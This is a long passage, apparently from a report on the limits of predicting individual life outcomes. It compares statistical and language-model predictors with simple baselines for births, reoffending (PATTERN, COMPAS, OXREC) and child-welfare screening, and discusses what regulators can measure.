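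Newer methods did not improve predictions. One team fine-tuned a large language model on life histories written as text, and another trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on sequences of life events. Both reached an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of the winning model, which used an established method that combines many decision trees. Combining the best models did not help either. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who went on to have a child.

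The organisers then drew learning curves, which show how accuracy changes as a model learns from more cases. The register model's curve was nearly flat after about 100,000 people, and the survey model's after about 1,000. More records of the same sort would therefore remove little of the remaining error, but more information about each person might. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people covered by both.

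### How the Dutch researchers built a ceiling

Learning curves show where one method levels off, which may be well below the predictive ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only three facts matter: a person's age, whether they have a partner, and whether they intend to have a child within three years. They copied these facts from 1,231 women in the survey.

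In the simulation, everyone who has a partner and wants a child starts trying at once and keeps trying for three years. The program gives each person a monthly chance of conceiving and an age of sterility, both drawn at random from the ranges found in medical studies. Whether each pregnancy ends in a live birth is also random, with odds that depend on age. Nobody else has a child, except for some couples whose contraception fails.

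The researchers fitted a regression on the three facts to one part of the simulated population and tested it on another. Since nothing else affects births in this population, any remaining error is due to chance. The result depends on how many births come from failed contraception, which nobody knows exactly. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned. If failed contraception caused all of these, the highest possible F1 would be 0.88 for the registers and 0.86 for the survey. If it caused only 1% of births, the figures would be 0.96 and 0.94.

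The simulation leaves out much of what makes lives uncertain. Its couples never split up, change their minds or put off trying for a child, and its single people never meet anyone and have a child. It also omits luck in health and work. Including any of these would lower the ceiling on predictability. However, some of the variation that the simulation treats as luck comes from genes or environment, which better data might capture, and this would raise the ceiling. Sivak and colleagues think that the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate.

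The simulated regression uses people's intentions, which the registers do not record, so the ceiling for predictions from register data must be lower than the regression's score, by an amount nobody has measured. The gap between 0.59 and 0.88 therefore doesn't show how much a better method could gain from the same records. But the survey's best score, 0.76, is well below the lowest estimated ceiling, 0.86, so chance in conception and pregnancy can't explain all of the remaining error.

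### Can anyone know the ceiling?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can know how predictable an outcome is. They split the outcome into more parts than Lundberg and colleagues do:

outcome = current prediction + gain from better information + gain from a better-measured target + gain from a better model + ε

Pure chance, ε, is the only source of error that research can't reduce. The irreducible error in the earlier formula combines ε with error that better information would have removed, such as knowing about Lola's neighbour or the state of Hennessey's home. Researchers can measure the total but not how much of it is ε, because nobody can foresee what data people will be able to collect or how powerful methods will become. Until recently, for instance, nobody could collect epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work) on a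 large scale. Yan and Rahal worry that calling outcomes unpredictable will discourage policies that could prevent harm, and they think life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict.

The two groups agree on more than this suggests. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error for a fixed target and fixed information, and write that changing the task can reduce it. Yan and Rahal accept that ε may be large and that it depends on the time horizon, since a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now. They also co-wrote the Dutch study, with many others, and it gives its ceiling only under stated assumptions. The two groups still disagree about how far accuracy will rise with better data and methods, and recent systems offer some evidence on that.

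Life2vec, a transformer trained on registry data covering six million Danes, was the first well-known attempt to apply language-model technology to whole lives. Its results showed that the order of events in a person's life helps to predict death and other outcomes. One Dutch team fine-tuned life2vec for the births contest, and this was the transformer that finished just behind the decision trees. The comparison was unusually fair because all the models predicted the same target for the same people over a three-year horizon, and the competitors were strong.

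In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) took a language model that already contained general knowledge about jobs, schooling and illness, and trained it further on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given a history cut off at a random point, the model predicts the next event and the person's age when it happens. It did better than all the models it was compared with, especially on timing. But this task is easier than the one most agencies face, which is usually to predict whether a particular event will happen by a fixed date. The test cases always have a next event, and the prediction period lasts until that event happens. Some events also follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start.

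LifeSentence also predicted the course of the rest of people's lives, over an average of 23 years. Predictions from its versions needed about eight corrections on average to match what happened, compared with 20 or more for the neural networks trained from scratch. That is a real advance in long-range prediction. But a model can do well on this measure by getting the usual course of a life right, and a court or an employer wants to know who will depart from it.

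*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) presents Chiron, a model that predicts how individuals answer questions. Its training and test data together contain 288,307 records of people's questionnaires, writing and choices. In most tests of individual prediction, the researchers hid some of a person's answers and had the model predict them from the rest. Someone's views on work and family may reveal what they think about cheating on taxes, but no time passes between the information and the outcome, so events can't intervene as they did for Bella.

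Chiron is compared mainly with other language models, which may be easy to beat. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, asked four language models to estimate people's current life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. All four did worse than a linear regression fitted to the same survey. Those models were small or are now old, and nobody had trained them for the task, so newer ones may do better. The result still shows why a regulator should also ask for a regression's score.

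| System and task | Time horizon | Result | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec, fine-tuned: will this person have a new child? | Three years | F1 of 0.57 | 0.59, decision trees |
| LifeSentence: type of the next life event | Until that event | 61.6% correct | 58.2%, decision trees |
| LifeSentence: type of the next event and age at it | Until that event | 35.3% correct | 15.0%, decision trees |
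| Chiron: a person's hidden answers | Mostly none | Accuracy of 0.50 | 0.42, another language model |
| Four general language models: life satisfaction now | None | Average error of 1.57 to 1.80 points | 1.37, linear regression |

None of these results shows a new method greatly improving the prediction of one specified event over several years. They do support Yan and Rahal's point that new kinds of information can matter. Yan and Rahal mention children's autobiographical essays, and *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports success with essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Its authors caution that the finding may not apply to today's pupils.

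In the Dutch contest, the most valuable information was also something people had written down, in this case their plans. Without it, the two survey models that the organisers retrained did much worse, and nothing else in the survey made up for the loss. It is harder to improve predictions this way in the settings where a predictability screen would matter most. A survey respondent has no reason to lie about wanting a baby, but a defendant or job applicant who knows that the answer will affect the decision has a strong reason to give the most favourable one.

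### What a regulator can measure

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, researchers must rule out other explanations for low contest scores, such as too few cases or unobserved variables, before concluding that an outcome is unpredictable. The Fragile Families Challenge can't rule out a shortage of cases, since its teams had far more variables than families. The Dutch registers largely rule out that explanation, at least for the methods that the teams tried. No contest can rule out a missing variable that nobody has thought to collect.

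A regulator can't prove that an outcome is unpredictable in principle. The Dutch researchers could estimate a ceiling on predictability only because doctors have measured how often couples conceive and how often pregnancies fail. There are probably no comparable measurements for outcomes such as a new arrest or a poor year of sales.

A system's current accuracy is much easier to establish. The developer tests the system on people who were not in its training data, preferably from a later period, and has it predict as far ahead as the decision requires. The regulator can then compare the result with the best simple alternative. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to ask whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the setting, whether a complex model beats simple models or experts there, and whether the improvement justifies the work of building, testing and understanding it.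 In the Dutch survey, a complex model would have had to predict better than a single question about people's plans.

Learning curves, which show how accuracy changes as the developer adds cases, help a regulator judge promises of improvement. If accuracy is still climbing, a larger sample may be worth waiting for. If the curve is flat and several unrelated methods make the same mistakes, a developer who promises better results should have to name the new information or new target that will produce them.

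The time horizon can be tested in the same way. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, give the example of farmers who need weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time. If forecasts are that accurate only up to 10 days ahead, money spent on monthly forecasts is wasted. A regulator could ask a developer to report a score's accuracy at three months, one year and two years, and permit its use only over horizons where it is accurate enough for its purpose.

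Any such finding should include a date, because Yan and Rahal are right that information and methods improve. Statistics Netherlands updates its registers continuously, so researchers can keep the finding current by repeating the Dutch contest's task for later years and checking whether the best score has changed.

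## How well can reoffending be predicted?

Courts, prisons and probation services have scored people on their risk of reoffending since at least the 1990s, and researchers have compared the scores with what tens of thousands of people went on to do. The scores rank people by risk much better than chance. But complex methods have predicted reoffending little better than simple ones, and most people the tools flag as at risk of violent crime are not arrested for it in the next few years.

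### What the scores decide

COMPAS, from the company Equivant (formerly Northpointe), bases its scores on questions that defendants answer after arrest, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, one model predicts any reoffending and another violent reoffending. Each gives a score from 1 to 10, with 1–4 labelled low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that officials in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, used the scores to set bail and that judges in nine states received scores of this kind at sentencing.

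Before trial, judges use the PSA, the points tally described earlier, when deciding whether to release a defendant unconditionally, attach conditions, set money bail or order detention. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk tools for such decisions, according to Liu and colleagues.

US federal prisons use PATTERN to predict reoffending, a tool Congress called for in the First Step Act of 2018. It has separate versions for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending. Each version adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record, past violence, misconduct in prison and completed programmes, and converts the total into a minimum, low, medium or high risk level. The level affects how long people stay in prison. Prisoners without a disqualifying offence earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum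 or low risk for both kinds of reoffending earn 15.

### Any arrest and violent arrest

The latest published check of PATTERN is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The law calls for a review every year, but as of January 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons listed no newer one. The reviewers followed 40,293 people for three years after they left federal prison in the year to September 2019. They calculated the scores later from old records, so the scores could not have influenced what happened to them.

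"Any reoffending" here means a new arrest or a return to federal custody, excluding traffic offences other than drink- or drug-driving. For precision and recall, everyone rated medium or high risk counts as flagged.

| Within three years of release | Men, any | Men, violent | Women, any | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 19% | 31% | 5.5% |
| Rate at minimum risk | 10% | 1.5% | 7% | 2% |
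| Rate at low risk | 31% | 10% | 34% | 7% |
| Rate at medium risk | 59% | 21% | 56% | 17% |
| Rate at high risk | 78% | 39% | 70% | 21% |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 68% | 32% | 61% | 18% |
| Recall | 70% | 78% | 36% | 24% |

For men, the AUC is almost the same for any reoffending and for violent reoffending, but precision falls by half because violent reoffending has a lower base rate, as in the earlier worked example. PATTERN flagged about 16,000 men for violence, and roughly 10,900 of them had no violent arrest in three years. The flag was still informative, since only 8% of the unflagged men had a violent arrest. But a regulator who saw only the AUCs would conclude that the general and violent versions were equally good grounds for keeping someone in prison longer.

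COMPAS shows the same drop. Angwin and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Of the people COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61% had a new arrest within two years. Of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20% were arrested for one. In data from the same county, the base rates were about 48% for any new arrest and 11% for a violent one, so a flag for violence nearly doubled a person's estimated chance of a violent arrest.

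The investigation became famous for finding that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among defendants who went on to reoffend, COMPAS gave low scores to white defendants more often than to Black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) confirmed that Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score were rearrested at about the same rate. Both findings can be true because, as explained earlier, the groups' base rates differ.

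### Tests of a ceiling

The best-known test of whether such tools can improve is *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018). In it, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each guess whether they were right. They were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Since 48% of the defendants reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 52% of the time.

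Dressel and Farid's formula, which used only age and number of prior convictions, predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS. More complicated algorithms never beat the formula. Farid said in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that this suggests "there's no signal" left for a cleverer method to find.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Judges rarely learn how their predictions turned out, and they read long files rather than five well-chosen facts. The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 participants, giving some no feedback, showing some ten more facts about matters such as work and drug use, and asking some to judge groups with low base rates.

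The original result held under the original conditions, where people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. For violent crime, where the base rate was 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback but only 60% without it, because they overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether COMPAS had any skill.

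Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well each method ranked people by risk. In one state, where 9% of the group returned to prison, they measured what share of those people each method placed in the riskier half of the group. Participants given the additional facts placed 58% of them there, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. An established checklist, the LSI-R, placed 74% there, and the researchers' own regression placed 80%.

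With the ten additional facts, the regression ranked people by risk more accurately, but its share of correct yes-or-no predictions hardly changed. Almost nobody in these groups had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best prediction was "no" for nearly everyone, whatever facts the model used. Dressel and Farid's ceiling therefore applies to the few facts in the Broward County file and to one measure of accuracy. Scientific American reported that researchers from the 2018 study contested the new results. The participants in both studies were members of the public reading written summaries, so neither study measures how well a judge predicts in court.

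In 2021, the National Institute of Justice ran a contest that compared many forecasting methods on the same data, the records of more than 25,000 people paroled in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Teams estimated each person's probability of a new arrest in the first, second and third year. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) reports the results as Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an arrest and 0 for none, so lower is better. In the table, the baseline forecast for each man is the past arrest rate of a group defined by age, race or both.

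| Men on parole | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, among men not yet rearrested | 31% | 25% | 21% |
| Error of the best baseline | 0.210 | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Error of the winning entry | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.146 |
| Reduction in error | 10% | 17% | 9% |

The winning entry for the first year has an R-squared of about 0.11, below the 0.19 that the best Fragile Families team reached for school grades, although yes-or-no outcomes tend to score low on this measure. The baseline was weak because it ignored criminal records, and a formula that counted prior arrests would probably have closed part of the gap between the baseline and the winning entry. The large gain in year 2 may be partly an artefact. From that year, teams could use data on each person's supervision, such as the rate of delinquency reports. These figures were averages over all three years, so they could include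 information from after the period being forecast.

The winning teams used many methods. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, January 2025) concluded that the differences between the winners' scores had no practical importance. Seven teams added outside data, mostly from the census. One brought in measures of traffic, housing and access to food. The added data improved predictions too little to help a parole officer, perhaps because the organisers had blurred each person's location to protect privacy.

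Accuracy has barely changed since. The US Justice Department's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reported AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79 for PATTERN, and the 2024 review reported AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. *Model Performance*, an undated personal project and so weaker evidence, reported an AUC of about 0.70 on the Georgia data for a popular method that combines many decision trees. The method's Brier score was better than a logistic regression's by at most 0.006. All these systems used short lists of coded facts. A language model that read whole case files would have more information, and Lin and colleagues' regression shows that more information can improve a ranking.

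### Arrests stand in for crimes

All these figures measure how well a tool predicts an official response to crime, usually an arrest. Police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people. How much these errors distort a tool's measured accuracy depends on whom police arrest.

Arrest data can make a prediction tool look less accurate than it is. Suppose 500 of 1,000 released people commit a new crime, and police arrest 400 of them and nobody else, with luck alone deciding which offenders are caught. The 600 people without an arrest then include 100 offenders, or one in six. Suppose also that a tool distinguishes offenders from non-offenders with an AUC of 0.80. It can't distinguish offenders who were arrested from those who weren't, so its AUC for those comparisons is 0.50. Its AUC measured against arrests is therefore 5/6 × 0.80 + 1/6 × 0.50 = 0.75. Its measured precision is also too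 low, because some people counted as false positives did commit a crime.

Uneven policing can instead make reoffending look more predictable than it is. If officers patrol one neighbourhood heavily, its residents are arrested more often than people elsewhere who behave the same way, both before and after a tool scores them. Past arrests then predict future arrests partly because both depend on where the police were. The tool's AUC for arrests could be higher than its AUC for crimes, and arrest records alone cannot show by how much.

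The same uncertainty affects comparisons between groups. The National Institute of Justice found that Black, Hispanic and Asian people had fewer new arrests than white people with the same score on PATTERN's general version, so the tool overstated their risk of arrest relative to white people's. If police also arrest members of these groups more readily for the same conduct, the tool overstates their risk of committing a crime by even more.

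A tool could predict convictions instead of arrests. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a conviction-based measure, but the 2024 review said nobody knew when it would be ready. Using convictions would exclude arrests that didn't lead to one. But it would also miss more real crimes and lower the base rate, so a tool's precision would probably fall even if its forecasts were just as good.

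### Outcomes nobody can observe

A defendant detained until trial cannot miss a court date or commit a crime on the street, so the records show these outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. It is an extreme case of the decision dependency described earlier, because everyone in the usable data received the same decision.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. In court, the judge learns that 40 of them have threatened a witness or have nowhere to live, and detains them. If the judge had released everyone, 24 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60 would have been arrested again. The data include outcomes only for the 60 who were released, so the tool estimates a 20% risk for people with this record, when the true figure for all 100 is 36%. Checking the tool on released defendants would reveal no error, since 20% of them are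 arrested again. The error would appear only when the court began to trust the low score and release people it used to detain.

Detention can also make a tool look worse than it is. If judges detain mostly people with high scores, the released defendants have more similar scores and are harder to rank, so the AUC falls. Developers reporting a pretrial tool's AUC should therefore say what share of defendants the courts released. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can learn more by comparing the defendants of lenient and strict judges, as a study of bail decisions in New York did.

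The problem is smaller for tools such as PATTERN, because most prisoners eventually leave prison. The PATTERN review still left out people whom another authority was waiting to take into custody. It also left out about 6% of the rest, mostly people who had entered prison before September 2006, so it provides little evidence about those who served the longest sentences.

### Which target, and whose data

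PATTERN was more accurate over longer periods, contrary to what the contests on life outcomes would suggest. For any reoffending by men, the AUC rose from 0.750 after one year to 0.767 after two and 0.775 after three. The share of high-risk men who had reoffended rose from 54% to 70% to 78%. An arrest in the first year also counts at the end of the third, and the exact timing of an arrest matters less over a longer period. Part of the rise in AUC occurred because the developers fitted PATTERN to three-year outcomes. The National Institute of Justice expects that a version fitted to one-year outcomes would predict them better. For violent reoffending by men, the AUC was about the same over all three periods.

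Recent information improves prediction. Using each man's first assessment in prison instead of his last lowered the three-year AUC for any reoffending from 0.775 to 0.739. The review's headline range comes from last assessments, but prisoners earn credits throughout their sentences, based partly on earlier, less accurate scores.

Precision is highest for any reoffending over three years, but that target gives a judge little reason to detain anyone because it counts minor offences. In the COMPAS data, for example, driving with an expired licence counted as a new crime. Most flags are wrong for the violent crimes that could justify detention.

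A tool's accuracy in one place is weak evidence of its accuracy in another. The Dutch probation service has used OXREC, a tool developed at Oxford University, since 2018. It uses 13 facts about a person, including age, sex and drug use, to estimate their chance of reoffending within two years. Probation officers include the estimate in their advice to prosecutors and courts, but may depart from it if they give reasons. In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a review of the service's tools.

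OXREC's developers fitted its formula to Swedish prisoners from 2001–2009. The Dutch service also applies it to suspects and to convicted people who have never been in prison, and defines 11 of the 13 facts differently. For example, having a job meant paid work in Sweden, but the Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after children. The AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in a Dutch validation. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the first worked example, a cut-off that flags 30% of the people who do not reoffend would flag about 67% of reoffenders at the Swedish AUC, but only about 55% at the Dutch one.

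The validation also showed that OXREC overestimated risk in the Netherlands, so its developers lowered everyone's estimate by the same adjustment. That corrects the average but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The service dropped two of the formula's inputs without refitting it. The software treats everyone as having no severe mental illness, so its estimates are too low for people who have one.

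The inspectorate then found errors in the software. The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and entered the wrong weight for drug problems. Using simulations, the inspectorate estimated that the faults in the method and software together put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for any reoffending (14% too low and 7% too high) and about 6% for violent reoffending. It did not examine how far the wrong scores changed the service's advice or judges' decisions, but it found OXREC estimates in 97 published court rulings.

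The same label also means different levels of risk on different tools. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the service also uses a checklist called STATIC-99R, on which "high" risk starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending. On OXREC, "high" starts at 50% for any reoffending and 30% for violent reoffending. Officers who use STATIC-99R see only the label, not the percentage.

The inspectorate recommended that the service regularly validate its tools on the people it scores, refit OXREC periodically and check the software after every change. The service could have refitted OXREC with the data it had collected since 2018, but had not done so.

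## How well can harm to a child be predicted?

Child-welfare tools usually predict a child's removal from home, and the agency that reads the score also starts the process that can end in removal. This is more awkward than a court's use of risk scores, because courts don't make the arrests that the scores predict. The best-documented child-welfare example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

### From a phone call to a score

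Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every call that alleges abuse or severe neglect. The tool covers only the other calls, such as those about lesser neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, which the county may decide not to investigate. The call screener checks the names of everyone involved against the county's linked records. For the version introduced in late 2018, the developers started with 451 facts about each child and family, and the LASSO kept 126 of them. According to Allegheny County, these include the number of calls about the child in the past 90 days, the mother's age at the birth, the time a parent has spent in the county jail and the local poverty rate.

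The resulting score is a rank from 1 to 20. Each step covers 5% of the cases used in development, so a 20 means the child's estimated chance of removal is in the top 5%, not that removal is certain.

Screeners see one score for the whole family, that of its highest-scoring child. *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the tool, gives the example of three children with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The family gets the high-risk notice even though the call concerns only the child who scored 5. According to the audit's calculations, the county would mark 33% of Black households and 20% of other households as high-risk under this policy.

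When a family has a low score and no young children, the software shows a low-risk notice and sets the decision to "do not investigate" unless a supervisor overrides it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that investigators never see the score, so it can't sway their conclusions after a home visit.

### Accuracy from one version to the next

The first version, in use until November 2018, had two models. One predicted removal and the other predicted another call about a child whose case the county had not investigated. Screeners saw whichever score was higher. The county dropped the second model because families in custody disputes can be the subject of many calls without any serious abuse, and because its scores added nothing to the first model's when the developers compared both with children's later injuries.

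The developers first reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, but later said this was too high because they had put some children in the training data and their siblings in the test data. Siblings share many of the same records, so the model was tested partly on families from its training data. For the second version, the developers kept siblings in the same dataset and compared four methods. The precision and recall figures in the table are for the high-risk flag.

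| Second version, test data | Plain regression | LASSO (chosen) | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Share of calls flagged | 23% | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Precision | 35% | 48% | 48% | 46% |
| Recall | 39% | 54% | 57% | 57% |

These figures imply a base removal rate of about 21%. With the chosen method, a child was later removed in 48% of flagged calls and about 13% of the others. That difference is useful to someone deciding whom to visit, but more than half of the flagged calls did not lead to a removal, and the flag missed nearly half of the calls that did.

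Three different methods gave almost the same result, as in the Fragile Families Challenge, which suggests that the records limit accuracy more than the choice of method does. The plain regression was a weak baseline because, with 451 variables, it can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. A short formula using a few facts, such as the child's age and the number of past calls, would have been a stronger baseline. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites an internal county report that found an AUC of 0.72 for the Allegheny tool. By 2023 the county was using a third version of the tool.

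According to the county's review, researchers in California, including one of the Allegheny tool's developers, built a similar model and compared it with a version of Structured Decision Making, a checklist used in about two-thirds of states. Of the 7% of children the model rated most at risk, 75% entered foster care, compared with 50% of the 7% the checklist rated most at risk.

### Removal is not the same as harm

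An agency wants to prevent serious injury and death, but these are too rare in the records to be a workable target. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, hospitals recorded about one visit with a maltreatment diagnosis for every 80 children in the comparison group. At that base rate, a tool with fairly low error rates would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, as the earlier worked example showed.

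Hospital diagnoses also miss much maltreatment, many incidents are never reported, and children often recall incidents poorly or selectively. Grimon and Mills calculated that most first-time confirmed victims in California had been the subject of an earlier call that nobody investigated. The developers chose to predict removal from the home because it is more common and a court records every case.

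Removals depend on what the agency does as well as on how much danger a child is in. Suppose 200 families score 20 and another 200 score 10, and that each group has 20 children in enough danger for an investigator to seek removal. Before the tool, the agency investigates half of each group and removes 10 children from each. Once it starts following the scores, it investigates 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, and removes 18 children from the first and 6 from the second. High scorers now appear three times as likely to need removal, though the danger is the same in both groups.

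The developers avoided the simplest form of this error by using only calls the county had investigated. In the example, 10% of the investigated children in each group are removed, so the false difference disappears. The training calls also dated from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed. But a model retrained on later calls would learn from investigations earlier scores had prompted.

The developers had 82,211 records, each for one child on one call, but used only the 45,801 that led to an investigation. This creates the selective-labels problem described for bail. Nobody knows how many of the other 36,410 would have ended in removal if someone had visited, yet the tool now also scores families like those in the excluded records.

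The developers compared the score with hospital records to check that it reflects harm as well as official action. After a call, children with the high-risk flag had 1.73 times the odds of an injury visit that other children had, and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an abusive injury. The developers also looked at cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause, and found no clear link overall. Among children who were not Black, however, those with the flag had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit, about the same as for abusive injury (1.60). So part of the link with injuries may come from something other than maltreatment, such as which families use that hospital. The injury results are still the best evidence that the score measures more than the county's usual practices.

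### The English test

The clearest example of researchers setting a pass mark in advance comes from England. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, worked with four local authorities for 18 months and published its results in September 2020. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services*, the researchers built 24 models to predict eight outcomes. Each model started from a point at which a social worker had to decide whether and how far to intervene, and predicted whether the case would later escalate.

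The pass mark was an average precision of 0.65. To calculate average precision, an analyst ranks the cases from highest to lowest score and works down the list. At each case that had the outcome, the analyst notes the share of cases so far that had it, then averages these shares. A random ranking scores about the same as the base rate. The researchers thought 0.65 was too low for a model in real use, but a useful minimum.

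None of the 24 models reached it. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers said this was easy to achieve because the models were mostly right about children who were not at risk. Michael Sanders, a co-author of the study, told Community Care that the onus is now on anyone who says such predictions work to publish how well their models perform. Wang and colleagues later placed the same burden on developers.

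The pass mark was very demanding because seven of the eight outcomes had base rates between 2% and 7%. At a base rate of 5%, a model needs an AUC of about 0.95 to reach an average precision of 0.65, if scores follow bell curves of equal width as in the first worked example. The Allegheny tool would almost certainly have failed too, since only about 55% of the children with its top score were removed within two years. The English models could not pick out individual children reliably, but nobody tried them in practice, so the result doesn't show whether social workers would have made better decisions with them.

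### A trial with real families

Grimon and Mills ran such a test in one of Colorado's largest counties, which Allegheny's review identifies as Larimer. Much the same team had built the county's tool, which also predicted removal within two years and had an AUC of 0.76. It drew mainly on the family's past contact with child-welfare services and used nothing from the current call. Staff could already look up nearly all of this information.

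In this county, teams of about five workers decide together which calls to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned families to two groups, and the team could see the score for only one of them, after hearing the allegation. The researchers followed the 4,681 children in the trial through statewide hospital records. In the table, the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

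| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment diagnosis | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

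All six measures improved, but none met the usual standard of a p-value below 0.05. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. There were roughly 3 fewer injury visits per 100 children.

Teams investigated about 30% of calls whether or not they saw the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring families more often. The improvement seems to have come from choosing better among families with similar scores. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% otherwise. Teams that saw the score also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often in their meeting notes. Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of the family's history let workers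 concentrate on the new allegation. They can't rule out that any reminder of that history would have helped, regardless of the score.

Several things weaken the result. The researchers specified the hospital measures in September 2022, six months after the trial ended, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, although they had only just received the guide to the data. They decided even later to combine the measures into this index. The reported fall in injuries was 29% in the January 2025 version of the paper and 21% in the February 2026 version. Only 170 of the children were Black, so the finding that the score reduced unequal treatment of Black families is tentative. The trial also took place in one mostly white county where teams make the decisions, whereas in many agencies one screener and a supervisor do.

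A second randomised trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), reached a broadly similar conclusion. It covered 4,752 children in Northampton County, where supervisors of investigations received a score for some cases. For the children at highest predicted risk, supervisors who saw the score made more foster placements and provided more services, and there were fewer new reports of maltreatment. These children may have been safer, though fewer reports are also likely when a child no longer lives at home.

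The evidence on Allegheny County's tool comes only from before-and-after comparisons. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, found that removals within six months of an investigation fell by 2.7 percentage points for calls the tool scored and by 1.5 points for abuse calls, which it does not score. They warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effect from other policy changes or the pandemic.

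### When caseworkers ignore the score

A score can help only if someone uses it. In the early years of Allegheny's tool, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the recommendations to investigate high-scoring families. Some overrides were probably wise. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the glitch mentioned earlier and found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which the screeners had not seen, better than the wrong ones on their screens.

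The closest look at such decisions comes from Douglas County, Colorado, which has a similar tool. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 recorded meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score, which they opened after an initial discussion.

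Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the probability of removal for each score, but the teams discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

Caseworkers took a score as confirmation when it agreed with their view and usually explained it away when it did not. They said, for example, that the tool gave too much weight to old events or did not use the current allegation. They were right that it did not use the current allegation. Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports, with scores of 16 and 20, on which a score changed the decision. They also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, though 207 reports are too few to rule out a modest one. The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, when caseworkers had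 little training in how it worked.

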